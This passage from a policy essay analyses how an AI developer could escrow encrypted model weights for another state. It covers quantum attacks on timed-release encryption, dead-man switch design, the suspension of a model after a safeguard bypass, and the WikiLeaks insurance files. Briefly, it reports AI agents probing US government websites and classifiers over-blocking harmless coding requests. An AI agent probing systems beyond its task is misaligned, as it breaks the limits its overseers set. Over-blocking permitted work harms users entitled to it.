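| Pappalardo and colleagues | 2,048-bit modulus | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
| Babbush and colleagues | 256-bit curve | under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes |
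| Cain and colleagues | 256-bit curve | about 26,000 | about 10 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | 256-bit curve | at most 30,000 | about an hour |

These designs all exist only on paper, and the smallest come mainly from companies with a stake in the hardware. Most of Pappalardo's co-authors work at Alice & Bob, which develops cat qubits, and many of Cain's work at the start-up Oratomic. Pappalardo and colleagues assume that a qubit will go about 100 years without a bit flip, far longer than anyone has measured. If a qubit went only an hour without one, their design would need about 45,000 qubits to factor the modulus.

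Existing machines are much smaller. In March 2026, Cain and colleagues reported that experimenters had computed with error correction on up to 500 atoms, and had trapped 6,100 without computing on them. Their 26,000-atom design needs about fifty times as many working qubits, and Google's needs a thousand times as many. Error correction would also have to run faster, since Cain and colleagues assume a millisecond per cycle and a recent experiment took several.

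Better algorithms keep reducing what an attacker would need. The circuits in Sharma and Lau's *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) need 15 per cent fewer Toffoli gates at 1,461 logical qubits, and 46 per cent fewer at 1,806, than the best versions of Gidney's that use no more logical qubits. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) splits an attack on Bitcoin's 256-bit curve into 102 shorter runs. This makes the largest run almost four times smaller, measured by logical qubits times Toffoli gates, so the machine can tolerate a higher error rate, but the total work rises almost ninefold. That would take too long for a thief trying to take bitcoins during a ten-minute payment, but someone attacking a file sealed until 2042 has years.

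A cannot count on hearing about every advance. Babbush and colleagues at Google withheld their circuits and published only a cryptographic proof that they had them, because they feared that attackers would use the details. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) soon publicly described circuits for the same step. Contributors to an open leaderboard have also cut the resources needed for that step by 86 per cent, according to Guang and colleagues. Google's secrecy has not stopped others from improving the attack, but a government with a better one might keep it secret.

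### Is drand's curve any stronger?

The estimates for 256-bit curves do not apply directly to drand, which uses a curve called BLS12-381. Its points have 381-bit coordinates, so some parts of the quantum computer's memory would have to be 50 per cent larger. Babbush and colleagues did not make a rigorous estimate for this curve, but they expect the first machines that can break 256-bit curves to break it too. Their circuits need about 4.5 logical qubits per bit, or about 1,200 for a 256-bit curve. At that rate, BLS12-381 would need roughly 1,700.

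A much larger curve would not help for long. Babbush and colleagues suggest that a 1,024-bit curve might need almost 5,000 logical qubits and 64 times the running time, or about a day instead of twenty minutes. Longer moduli would not help for long either. By Gidney's estimates, factoring a 3,072-bit modulus, the length Rivest chose for his second puzzle, takes about three times as many Toffoli gates and 1.5 times as many logical qubits as factoring a 2,048-bit one.

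Curves like drand's also have a weakness that doesn't require a quantum computer to exploit. The pairing that makes tlock possible also lets an attacker move the problem of finding s from the curve into a different number system, where other attacks apply. In 2016, Taechan Kim and Razvan Barbulescu published a faster attack in that system. Older 256-bit pairing curves had an estimated strength of 128 bits, meaning an attack would take about 2^128 steps. Some estimates then fell to around 100 bits. That cut the work by a factor of over 200 million, but it was still far too much to carry out. Designers responded with larger curves, including BLS12-381. Another discovery like this could come during a fifteen-year seal.

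### A file sealed in 2027 for 2042

None of these papers predicts when a large enough quantum computer will exist, but governments still have to set dates. Gidney supports a draft plan from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to deprecate vulnerable systems after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. He does not expect a large enough machine by 2030, but prefers "security to not be contingent on progress being slow". If A seals its weights in 2027 for release in 2042, the file will depend for its last seven years on encryption that NIST's draft would no longer allow.

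The table below shows when quantum computers would reach the published sizes if they grew from 500 qubits in March 2026 at either of two steady rates, chosen only for illustration. The lower figure in each range comes from Cain and colleagues and the higher one from Google's researchers, with 50% more qubits added for drand's larger curve.

| Lock | Physical qubits needed | Size doubles every year | Size doubles every two years |
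|---|---|---|---|
| B's public key, on an ordinary 256-bit curve | 26,000 to 500,000 | 2031 to 2036 | 2037 to 2046 |
| tlock, on BLS12-381 | 39,000 to 750,000 | 2032 to 2036 | 2038 to 2047 |
| Time-lock puzzle with a 2,048-bit n | 102,000 to 1 million | 2033 to 2037 | 2041 to 2048 |
| 256-bit cipher on the weights | no practical attack known | – | – |

If quantum computers double in size every year, all three vulnerable locks fail at least five years early. If they double every two years, tlock lasts until 2042 on Google's figures but fails about four years early on Cain and colleagues' figures. The calculation counts only qubits, so poor error rates could delay an attack and better algorithms could bring it forward. A should not rely on tlock alone for fifteen years. The risk looks much smaller for a seal of two or three years, since the earliest date in the table is 2031.

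An early opening in 2036 would release a nine-year-old model, a risk A might accept. A can also limit who benefits by using post-quantum encryption for B's lock. This encryption relies on problems that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently, and it already protects some internet traffic, as Babbush and colleagues note. An outsider who found s would still be unable to read K. B could read K without its own quantum computer by buying s, which is 32 bytes long, from someone who had one.

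### Why A cannot update the old copies

If quantum computers advance faster than expected, A can use stronger locks for new deposits but cannot change the copies it has already handed out. Anyone who has the encrypted weights and the wrapped key can store both and wait for a machine that can decrypt them.

Bitcoin has a similar problem. Babbush and colleagues count more than 1.7 million bitcoins in an early format that exposes their owners' public keys. Owners who have lost their private keys cannot move their coins to safer addresses. Bitcoin's users could agree to change the rules so that nobody can spend those coins, but no rule change can disable an encrypted weight file on somebody else's disk.

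If guards control every copy of a deposit, A can seal it again. What it must replace depends on what has leaked:

- If only the encrypted weights are out, the cipher still protects them. A seals K under a stronger mechanism, and the guards destroy the old wrapped key.
- If only the wrapped key is out, A must assume that someone will eventually recover K. It encrypts the weights with a new key, and the guards destroy the old encrypted copy.
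- If both are out, nothing A does will keep that copy closed.

As a compromise, B could therefore keep the two terabytes of encrypted weights at home while guards in several neutral states keep the wrapped key. Every few years, A would seal K again with the best method available. If A refused, the old wrapped key would stay in place and B could still open the file in 2042, so refusing would mainly increase A's own risk. The guards would destroy the old wrapped key only after B's inspectors confirmed that the new one contained the right K.

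But B would again depend on someone's cooperation. A could press the guards to withhold the wrapped key in 2042, which it could not do if B already had a copy. A would also have to trust that no guard had secretly copied a wrapped key before destroying it.

### What could replace the vulnerable locks?

Replacing tlock is harder than replacing B's lock, because the replacement must use identity-based encryption that resists quantum computers and lets many servers share the master secret. In 2023, Gailly and colleagues listed a quantum-resistant network as future work. drand still warns users that its encryption is vulnerable, and says that no such shared scheme is in widespread use.

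Cryptographers have had the theory for years. In 2008, Craig Gentry, Chris Peikert and Vinod Vaikuntanathan built identity-based encryption from lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Its security depends on how hard it is to find certain short distances in such a grid, and nobody knows a fast quantum method for finding them. In 2013, Rikke Bendlin, Sara Krehbiel and Peikert showed how a group could share the master secret. B would also need a group of operators to run such a system reliably until 2042. A network launched in 2030 could not protect copies that A had sealed to the old one.

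Shweta Agrawal, Giulio Malavolta and Tianwei Zhang proposed a lattice-based time-lock puzzle in 2024. A chain of hashes is an older and simpler option. It has no modulus to factor, and Grover's algorithm does not shorten it because the steps must still be done in order.

A could also combine the two mechanisms by splitting K into two parts that reveal nothing separately, sealing one with tlock and putting the other at the end of a hash chain. Someone with a quantum computer could get the first part early but would still have to work through the chain, and someone who finished the chain early with an unexpectedly fast chip would still need the signature for the 2042 round. The file would open early only if both mechanisms failed, but B would need both to work to open it in 2042.

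## Can the end of an AI service trigger release without false alarms?

Time-lock puzzles and drand rounds open B's file on a set date, whatever A does. A dead-man switch would release the key only after B's AI service stops, so it requires a reliable way to establish that B has lost the service and that A is responsible.

### From train cabs to encrypted files

Steam locomotives carried a fireman as well as a driver, so somebody could usually stop the train if the driver collapsed. Drivers of electric trams and trains often worked alone, so manufacturers gave them a handle or pedal to hold down. If the driver let go, the power went off and the brakes came on. But in the Waterfall rail disaster of 2003, south of Sydney, the driver had a heart attack and his slumped body kept the pedal down. Many trains now also check that the driver is awake. In one common European system, the driver holds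 down a pedal but must release it briefly every 30 seconds, or the train makes an emergency stop.

Software versions check for a missed login or an unanswered email. Google, for example, lets people name someone who can use their account if they leave it inactive for a long time, three months by default.

All these switches have a signal that shows all is well, called a heartbeat, and a limit on how long it can be missing. Many then send a warning and act only if nobody restores the signal within a grace period.

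When a train's dead man's switch triggers by mistake, the driver can set off again after a few minutes. If a switch releases A's weights by mistake, A can never get them back, so that switch has to be much slower to act. But when the service really has ended, a slower switch leaves B without a model for longer.

### Two ways to build the switch

In the first design, a group of servers watches the service and holds the key:

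1. A encrypts K with B's public key and splits the result into shares for 15 servers in different countries. Any eight shares can rebuild it.
2. Each server tests B's AI service every day and records the last day on which it worked.
3. After 60 days without a working service, the server publishes a warning, which starts a grace period of 30 days.
4. If the service has not resumed by then, the server sends its share to B.

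Each server keeps its own count, so one faulty server can release only its own share. Eight operators can still open the file early or block its release, as in a treaty network with the same threshold.

The second design uses drand and doesn't need anyone to watch the service. On 1 January, A seals K to a round on 1 April and gives B the wrapped key. On 1 February, if the service is still running, A replaces this with a wrapped key that opens on 1 May, and A repeats the process every month. If A ends the service, the replacements stop, and the last wrapped key opens within three months.

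This fails if B keeps the January copy, because B can open it on 1 April even if the service has run every day. Gailly and colleagues point out that once the set time has passed, even the person who encrypted a file cannot stop others from decrypting it.

The bitcoin company described earlier could replace its puzzles safely because it moved the coins each time, which made the old puzzles worthless. Gailly and colleagues suggest tlock for similar transfers, and drand also lists passing on passwords at death as a use. An owner who is still alive could change the password before the old one is released, but A cannot make B's old copy of the weights worthless in the same way.

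Neutral guards could hold the wrapped keys instead, but a single guard could defeat the scheme by secretly giving B a January copy. A could split each wrapped key among the guards to prevent this, but that would be the first design again, except that drand would delay the opening of a leaked copy by up to three months.

### Who should send the heartbeat?

A could send a signed message each month confirming that it still serves B, but A could keep sending it after cutting B off. B could confirm that it still receives the service, but B could fall silent whenever it wanted the weights. A can prevent a release forever if the switch requires silence from both, and B can cause one at will if silence from either is enough. The servers therefore have to observe the service themselves, and A and B have to agree beforehand on what the servers should look for.

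Uptime, the share of the time that a service works, is the obvious measure. A rule requiring 99 per cent uptime each month would allow about seven hours of failure. The servers should count only requests from B's own accounts, because B could lose all service while an average over all users barely changed. OpenAI's availability figures, for example, are averages over all subscription tiers, models and types of error, according to the status page that carries its *Disruption in service availabilty for Free and Go users* (2026).

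B also needs enough capacity. *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that demand for the new Astra model strained OpenAI's systems in September 2026, although the company had expanded its computing power 9.5-fold since 2023. An existing customer could have had perfect uptime while a new one could not sign up. The agreement would have to reserve a daily volume of work for B and set a maximum time for completing a standard task.

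It is harder to specify which model A must serve. If the agreement names one, B will soon have an outdated service, but a promise of "the latest model" is ambiguous. For example, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and only a few trusted partners received the less restricted Mythos 5. A and B could use the sealed model as a minimum. B's inspectors would have tested it at deposit, and any model A served later would have to score at least as well on similar tests. B would also be less tempted to provoke a release, since the service would usually be better than the sealed model.

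The agreement would also need to specify which users it covers. The June 2026 order applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States, so B might want protection for its citizens abroad as well as for its ministries and hospitals. The agreement would need a price limit too, perhaps the price A's own citizens pay, because A could otherwise end the service in practice by making it unaffordable.

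### Ordinary outages

At 11:36 pm Pacific time on 9 June 2025, a routine operating-system update cut many of OpenAI's AI servers off from the network. OpenAI reported that errors peaked at about 35 per cent in ChatGPT and 25 per cent in the API, with the worst period from 2 am to 8 am. Even if a quarter of API requests had failed throughout those six hours, that would have equalled an hour and a half without service, well within a 99 per cent monthly uptime limit.

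However, a single test request at the peak would have had a one-in-four chance of failing. The servers should therefore send many requests spread over the day and count the day as lost only if most of them fail. Under that rule, B would not have lost even one day to the outage.

The disruption of 7 June 2026 affected OpenAI's Free and Go users and ended about three hours after the company announced that it had found the problem. If the servers had tested the service through a free account, they might have detected the disruption, even though a ministry with a business account had not lost access. Neither case justified a release, and no sensible time limit would have triggered one.

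### The suspension of Fable 5

Fable 5 had been available for three days when the US order arrived. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the suspension, and customers got the model back the next day. A switch with a 14-day limit and no grace period would have released the weights on 26 June, five days before service resumed. If the agreement had promised B only that at least one Anthropic model would be available, even a one-day limit would not have triggered a release, because Anthropic kept all its other models running.

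There is a good case for release. The government's letter gave no details of its security concern, and on 26 June B could not have known whether it would wait five days or five years. There was also little doubt about who was responsible, because Anthropic announced the order the same day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

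But the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. These include classifiers, which are smaller, separate AI systems that screen requests for dangerous content. Releasing the weights would have given B the model without any classifiers. Anthropic maintains that the bypass exposed nothing unusual and that every other model it tested could reproduce the one working attack. Even if the government overreacted, a switch should not have fired, because a release would have been permanent, while the loss lasted less than three weeks and B would still have had Anthropic's older models.

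A 30-day limit would have avoided this, but it would let A cut B off for 29 days, restore the service for one, and start again. The servers could instead count lost days over a year and release the key after, say, 60. Ordinary outages of a few hours would add little to the total.

Under a rule that B must get the same treatment as A's own citizens, B could not have complained at first about losing access, because Anthropic had cut off Americans too. B would have had grounds to complain only from 26 June, when the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again while foreign partners kept waiting. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's analysis, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers to consider whether they need controls for checking users' nationality. With such controls, a company could obey the next order without cutting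 off Americans, and a test account in the United States would not detect the suspension.

### OpenAI's September pause

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Hours later it paused training of its latest models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), the company said it would resume only with additional safeguards and expected to have to pause again. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that training and internal use of the frontier models resumed on 1 October.

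The pause concerned OpenAI's own work, so it would not have triggered a switch that tested customers' access. It could have started the countdown on a switch that monitored news of a "pause" at OpenAI, or one that required A to keep developing new models for B. A precaution like this should not start the countdown, because if it put A's weights at risk, A would have a reason to keep training when it ought to stop.

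A similar pause could easily reach customers. For example, A might stop its models from searching the web or running programs but still let them answer questions. A heartbeat that asked a simple question would still succeed, even though B's engineers, who might rely on agents for most of their work, would have lost much of the service. The agreement could excuse a safety pause that also applies to A's own citizens and government, but only for a fixed number of days, because otherwise A could call any cut-off a safety pause.

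### How often would the switch fire by accident?

Suppose the servers check for one signal a month, and one time in a thousand the signal fails to arrive even though the service is still running. The chance of receiving all 120 signals in ten years is 0.999^120, or 89 per cent. If a single missed signal triggers a release, the chance of a false trigger in that time is therefore 11 per cent. On the earlier scale, where A loses 50 if the weights get out, A's expected loss from this risk alone is nearly 6.

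Requiring several misses in a row greatly reduces the risk of a false alarm, provided that the misses are independent. Two consecutive months have a one in a million chance of both being missed, and ten years contain 119 such pairs, so the chance of a false alarm over ten years is about 1 in 8,400.

Missed signals are often not independent, because whatever stops one may stop the next. Suppose there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance each month that a disaster begins and stops the signal for three months.

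| Consecutive misses needed | False trigger in ten years, independent misses only | False trigger in ten years, with rare disasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 12% |
| 2 | 1 in 8,400 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 1 in 8.5 million | 1.2% |

With disasters included, requiring a third miss adds almost no protection, and the risk is about 100,000 times what we would calculate by assuming that misses are independent. The 1 in 10,000 is only an illustration, and nobody has a good estimate of how often a war, a severed cable or a cyberattack would silence such a service for months. Requiring a fourth miss would prevent a false alarm from a disaster that lasts exactly three months, but not from one that lasts a year.

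Testing daily instead of monthly doesn't solve this either, because one cut cable can cause ninety failed daily tests just as it can cause three failed monthly ones. The time limit therefore has to be longer than the longest temporary interruption that A and B can foresee, however often the servers test.

A and B can also reduce the number of shared causes of false alarms. The servers could reach A by satellite as well as by cable, and if they were in many countries, a cable cut would disconnect only some of them. They should also run different software. In the 2025 outage at OpenAI, one update disabled many machines at once, and a faulty update to fifteen identical servers could make them all falsely report that A had stopped responding.

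In a war, the servers might correctly detect that the service had stopped but not who had stopped it. If a third state bombed A's data centres, A and B would both lose access. Both might then want a release, since it would give B a model when A could not provide one. But if the third state had also occupied B's capital, it might have B's private key.

### Can B cause a release?

Besides disconnecting its own cable, B could block A's addresses or refuse to pay. To catch this, A and B could route the service through relays in neutral states. The relays would record when a request went out and whether an answer came back, while the contents could stay encrypted. A day would count against A if a request reached A and no answer returned, but not if B sent no request.

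B could still fill its traffic with requests that A will probably refuse, such as borderline questions about computer security, and count each refusal as a failure. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that are likely harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The servers should therefore test the service with an agreed set of plainly harmless tasks rather than rely on B's complaints.

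An outsider could also attack the relays or A's data centres to set off a release, then steal the decrypted weights from B. The grace period gives A time to restore the service or open another route, but an attacker who knew the time limit would know how long the attack had to last.

### Can A keep the signal alive and spoil the service?

A has the opposite incentive, to keep the heartbeat going while B's service gets worse. The heartbeat shows only that the connection works, so A could slow the service, send B's requests to a weaker model or refuse more of them without triggering the release.

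Fable 5's return shows how hard such a change would be to judge. The restored service had a stricter classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Blocked requests went to an older model, Opus 4.8. Subscribers could use Fable 5 for only half of their weekly limit until 7 July, and needed separate credits after that.

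The testing group BridgeMind said its debugging score for Fable 5 had dropped from 86.2 to 25.9, and its score for refactoring (reorganising existing code) from 73.6 to 38.4. It blamed the new safeguards for sending too many tasks to Opus 4.8. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* notes that nobody had independently verified these results. If they were right, a switch that required B's service to keep half of its original debugging score would have started counting on the day access returned, even though uptime would have looked perfect. But the change applied to all customers, and Anthropic had made it to satisfy the government's safety concern.

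The servers would need to run their own tests with new questions each time, because A sees every question they send and could prepare for any that were repeated. They would also have to hide the tests among B's ordinary requests, or A could treat them differently. Even then, the servers could not tell from a fall in the score whether A was punishing B or protecting everyone. A and B could settle such disputes with refunds or fines, and reserve release of the key for a long and nearly complete loss of service. That would make a false trigger less likely, but A could then give B poor service for years as long as it paid the fines.

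## What did the WikiLeaks insurance files show about a threatened release?

Since 2010, WikiLeaks, which Julian Assange founded to publish leaked documents, has given large encrypted archives to anyone who wanted them and kept back the keys. It called these archives "insurance", and many people assumed that the keys would be released if a government harmed Assange or closed the site. This is similar to tying a dead-man switch to an AI model, which nobody has yet done.

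### The files, the hashes and the arrests

| Date | What WikiLeaks released | What happened to Assange |
|---|---|---|
| July 2010 | A 1.4 GB file | |
| December 2010 | | British police arrested him on a Swedish warrant |
| February 2012 | A 65 GB file | |
| June 2012 | | He took refuge in Ecuador's London embassy |
| August 2013 | Files of 3.6, 49 and 349 GB | |
| June 2016 | An 88 GB file | |
| October 2016 | Three hashes | Ecuador cut off his internet connection |
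| April 2019 | | Ecuador ended his asylum, British police arrested him, and the US unsealed charges |
| June 2024 | | He pleaded guilty to one US charge and went free |

There is no public record of anyone releasing the key to any of these files.

The first insurance file appeared a few days after WikiLeaks published some 77,000 US military documents on the war in Afghanistan. The Register's *Wikileaks publishes encrypted 'insurance' file* (2010) reported that it was encrypted with AES-256, a standard cipher with 256-bit keys. Associated Press' *WikiLeaks posts huge encrypted file to Web* (2010) reported that the US defence secretary would not rule out Assange as a target of the investigation into the leak. WikiLeaks did not explain the file, telling Associated Press (2010), "As a matter of policy, we do not discuss security procedures."

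WikiLeaks said more in August 2013, when it asked the public to copy three new files, whose sizes are listed in The Drum's *WikiLeaks releases encrypted 'insurance files' on Facebook and Twitter* (2013). It released them just before a US military court sentenced Chelsea Manning, the soldier who had leaked the Afghan documents. Common Dreams (2013) reported speculation that "insurance" was code for "back off". In a tweet quoted in International Business Times' *WikiLeaks Releases Massive 400 Gigabyte Encrypted ‘Insurance’ Files On Facebook* (2013), WikiLeaks instead said it was distributing encrypted copies of material it was going to publish "to nullify attempts at prior restraint", meaning court orders that forbid publication in advance. The tweet announcing the 2016 file, quoted in International Business Times' *WikiLeaks unleashes new 88GB 'insurance file' onto the web* (2016), likewise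 said "Protect our coming publications".

On 16 October 2016, WikiLeaks tweeted three hashes, each a string of 64 letters and digits. Mediaite's *WikiLeaks Claims ‘State Actor’ Sabotaged Julian Assange’s Internet Connection* (2016) reproduces them. WikiLeaks labelled them "John Kerry" (then US secretary of state), "Ecuador" and "UK FCO" (the British foreign ministry), and called them "pre-commitments". If WikiLeaks later published a file, anyone could hash it and compare the result with the tweeted hash. A match would show that WikiLeaks already had that exact file in October.

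Nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash, so most readers could learn nothing from the tweets. Arizona Daily Independent's *WikiLeaks Tweets Hash Codes, Worry For Assange, Damaging Info On Kerry Expected* suggested that they might have been meant for people who knew what was in the files and feared their release. A government with an identical copy of a document could hash it and learn that WikiLeaks had it too, but a difference of even one character would produce a completely different hash. A security researcher quoted in Associated Press' *Mystery swirls around Assange's status at Ecuadorean Embassy* (2016) took the tweets as a warning to the three named parties that WikiLeaks had material in reserve.

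Many other people thought the switch had been triggered. A 256-bit key is also 64 characters long when written in hexadecimal, which may have added to the confusion. Snopes' *WikiLeaks' Julian Assange Isn't Dead, Just Offline* (2016) describes onlookers concluding that Assange was probably dead. He had only lost his internet connection, and Reuters' *WikiLeaks Says It Was Ecuador That Shut Down Julian Assange’s Internet* (2016) reported that WikiLeaks blamed Ecuador. B could easily avoid this mistake by trying any supposed key on its own file.

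### Did the files deter anyone?

Schelling advised tying a threat to visible acts with exact limits. WikiLeaks did not say what the first file contained, what would trigger its release, or who had the key.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2010), in *WikiLeaks Insurance File*, wrote that the 1.4-gigabyte file might contain embarrassing documents or random data, with "no way to know" which. He explained that WikiLeaks could have proved the documents were real by encrypting each one with a separate key, asking an outsider to pick one at random in public, and publishing only that document's key. Repeating the test makes a bluff much harder. If half the documents were junk, ten random picks would all be genuine only about once in a thousand attempts.

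The supposed triggers, such as an arrest or an attack on the site, came from bloggers and journalists, as did the idea that supporters held the key. *Time-lock encryption* calls the idea about supporters a general assumption. It adds that if several people held the key, any one of them could have leaked it early, and that a single holder could have lost it or refused to publish it.

British police arrested Assange just over four months after the first file appeared, and again in 2019. Neither arrest led to a release. Outsiders do not know whether arrest was supposed to trigger one, so they cannot tell whether the mechanism failed, the keyholders decided not to release the key, or no automatic trigger ever existed.

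Nothing in the public record shows a government holding back because of an insurance file. The United States did not unseal charges against Assange until nearly nine years after the first file appeared, which might suggest that the files deterred it, but the delay has other explanations. He spent almost seven of those years in an embassy that British police could not enter without Ecuador's permission, and US officials had worried that charging him would leave newspapers that had printed the same documents open to prosecution.

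The purpose WikiLeaks gave in 2013 also weakens the files as a threat, because a government that expects WikiLeaks to publish the documents anyway has little to gain by leaving Assange alone. In the earlier terms, *p* and *q* are nearly equal, as with a date trigger.

Such copies do make sense as backups, however, as events at the Guardian in 2013 show. The newspaper held documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor who had leaked secrets of the US National Security Agency (NSA), and the British government wanted them destroyed. According to Vanity Fair, the editor, Alan Rusbridger, explained that other journalists had copies in Brazil and Berlin. He also sent some of the documents to New York. On 20 July, the editors destroyed the material in London with officials from the British agency GCHQ present, but the documents survived elsewhere. The journalists holding those copies already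 had access to the contents, whereas people who had downloaded an insurance file still needed WikiLeaks or one of its supporters to give them the key.

### The case for keeping governments guessing

In July 2013, members of a cryptography mailing list discussed how Snowden might arrange for a key to be released if something happened to him. One suggestion was to leave instructions with a lawyer. The pseudonymous StealthMonger (2013), in *dead man switch*, replied that the NSA could not verify such instructions but could not risk assuming they were a bluff, "and that's the strength of this idea".

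On this view, WikiLeaks had good reason to say so little about what would trigger a release and who held the keys. A government that knows the trigger can take any action short of it, and can arrest the keyholders if it knows who they are. An uncertain threat can also deter if the possible damage is large enough, as the earlier calculations for A showed.

Snowden's case offers some evidence of such fear. In Reuters' *Spies worry over 'doomsday' cache stashed by ex-NSA contractor Snowden* (2013), British and US intelligence officials said they were worried about an encrypted store of documents they believed he had put on a data cloud. It reportedly included the names of intelligence personnel and needed several passwords to open. Vanity Fair quotes the head of the NSA's investigation as saying, "We still don't know exactly what documents he took". But the United States had already charged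 Snowden and cancelled his passport, and it did not drop the case despite the worry.

B could not rely on A being unsure whether the file is real. A file of random data can protect Assange as long as governments think it might be real, but it would be useless to B, which needs a working model if the threat fails.

### Snowden's reported switch

The journalist Glenn Greenwald, who had received documents from Snowden, gave the first account of Snowden's arrangement. Lake's *Greenwald* reported in June 2013 that Snowden had given encrypted copies of his archive to several people, who would be able to open them if anything happened to him. According to Democracy Now!, Greenwald later told the Argentine newspaper La Nación that the US government should be "on its knees every day begging that nothing happen to Snowden".

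Many people took this as blackmail. In a reply that Common Dreams (2013) republished, Greenwald said he was describing precautions, and that he had no access to the "insurance" documents and no role in the switch. He argued that an attack on Snowden could easily lead to far more disclosures than journalists were making, because they were vetting the documents before publishing them. This gave the United States something to lose, since the most damaging documents might stay secret as long as Snowden was safe. The WikiLeaks files may not have given it anything similar to lose.

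Schneier (2013), in *Snowden's Dead Man's Switch*, thought the plan overlooked people who wanted the documents published. The switch might restrain the United States, but it would give those people a reason to kill Snowden. In Snowden's place, Schneier would worry more about being killed to get the documents released than about being killed to keep them secret.

Readers of his blog raised two objections. One was that the United States would now have to protect Snowden from everybody else, which might be what he wanted. The other was that a state able to kill him would probably want the documents, and would do better to bribe or threaten the people who held them. If the second objection is right, Snowden is less likely to be murdered, but the keyholders are in danger.

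Snowden later rejected the story for much the same reason as Schneier. "Who would set up a system that incentivizes others to kill them?" he asked Vanity Fair in 2014. He also told the magazine that he had no documents, as Common Dreams (2014) reported, though other people could still have had copies. He may have dismantled the arrangement by then, or it may never have worked as Greenwald described. It was never tested, because no one attacked him.

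Schneier's objection applies to sealed weights. If the loss of an AI service releases the key, outsiders who want the model have a reason to sabotage that service. The first reply also applies, since A would have to defend B's service against outsiders to keep its own weights secret. B would benefit from that defense, but A would accept the risk of losing its model to an attack it failed to stop.

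### How a book opened the diplomatic cables

In 2011 an encrypted WikiLeaks archive became readable by accident. It was separate from the insurance files, although people often confuse them. For example, one reader commenting on Schneier's 2013 post claimed, without giving evidence, that the insurance key had leaked.

The archive contained 251,287 US diplomatic cables, or messages between embassies and the State Department. It became readable in stages:

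1. In the summer of 2010, Assange put the encrypted archive on a server for David Leigh, a Guardian journalist. He wrote down most of the passphrase and told Leigh to remember one more word.
2. The file stayed on the server. Late that year, supporters who were copying WikiLeaks' material to keep it online spread this file as well, apparently without knowing what it was.
3. In February 2011, Leigh and his colleague Luke Harding published a book about WikiLeaks that printed the whole passphrase, including the extra word.
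4. In August, the German weekly Der Freitag reported that both the file and its passphrase were publicly available. Within days, other people had found them and put them together.

WikiLeaks then published all the cables itself in early September, without removing the names of people who had spoken to US diplomats in confidence. The newspapers that had worked with it condemned this. An Ethiopian journalist named in one of the cables fled his country after officials questioned him about it.

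WikiLeaks blamed the Guardian for printing the passphrase in a book. The Guardian said it had understood that the passphrase was temporary. But WikiLeaks could not change the passphrase on copies of the archive that other people already had. For about six months, anyone could have used the passphrase in the book to decrypt the archive, and WikiLeaks had no way to withdraw either the book or the archive.

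Nobody intended this early opening. Leigh had the passphrase for a legitimate purpose and did not know the file was circulating, and the supporters copying the file did not know he would print the passphrase. A's engineers could make the same mistake with a key they thought was only for a test. A should never use a test key on a file that leaves the building, and should give each copy of the weights its own key, so that one leaked key opens only one copy.

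### What a treaty would change

A would be depositing its own model by agreement, so B's inspectors could check the contents before anyone relied on them. They could use a version of Schneier's random test. A would prepare ten encrypted copies of the weights, each with a different key and its own wrapped key, and B would choose one to keep. A would open the other nine in a guarded room, where inspectors would run each model and then destroy the copies. A would also reveal the random numbers it used to wrap those nine keys, so the inspectors could repeat the wrapping and compare the results. If A had prepared one bad copy, B would have a one-in-ten chance of choosing it. The ten copies would take up only about twenty terabytes.

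The treaty could also name the keyholders and define the trigger. If B went without service for the agreed time and no key appeared, everyone would know the mechanism had failed. After Assange's arrests, nobody outside WikiLeaks could tell whether its release mechanism had failed.

The disadvantage of an exact trigger is that A knows how long it can cut B off without losing the weights. A and B could restore some uncertainty about the date without putting the release in doubt. For example, from the 45th day of a cut-off, the keyholders could use drand's public random numbers to hold a daily draw with a one-in-twenty chance of releasing the key. If no draw had released it by the 90th day, they would send it then. After five draws the chance of release would be about 23 per cent, above the 20 per cent that deterred A in the earlier example. A could not safely plan an 89-day cut-off, and B would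 know the latest date to expect its key.

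## Can a smart contract decide that a release condition has been met?

If A and B don't want keyholders to decide for themselves when to release K, they could write the rule into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that orders the release once A has cut B off for 90 days. On a large public blockchain, thousands of computers run the contract on the same data and compare results, so A would find it very hard to stop or change the program. But the contract can't keep K secret, because all those computers can read its data, and it can't check for itself whether A has cut B off, because it can only use data already on the blockchain.

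Every computer that runs the contract needs its data, so if A stored K there, B could read K on the first day. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (Li and Pournaras, 2026) describes a voting system that uses a public ledger but avoids this problem. Voters post encrypted ballots, and a separate committee holds pieces of the keys.

The contract also cannot look anything up. If it tried to fetch a web page from A's service, some of the computers running it might get an answer and others an error, so they would disagree about the result. It can use only data that somebody has sent to the blockchain, and it cannot check whether the data are true. Programmers call this the oracle problem. A and B therefore still need outsiders to hold the key and to report what has happened.

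### Could a proof of the event be the key?

In 2013, Sanjam Garg, Craig Gentry, Amit Sahai and Brent Waters proposed *witness encryption*, in which the sender locks a message with a mathematical statement. Anyone who has a proof of that statement, called a witness, can open the message without anyone else having to judge the proof or hand over a key. *Building Usable Witness Encryption* (2021) gives the example of a digital wallet that opens only for someone who can prove the Riemann Hypothesis, an unsolved problem.

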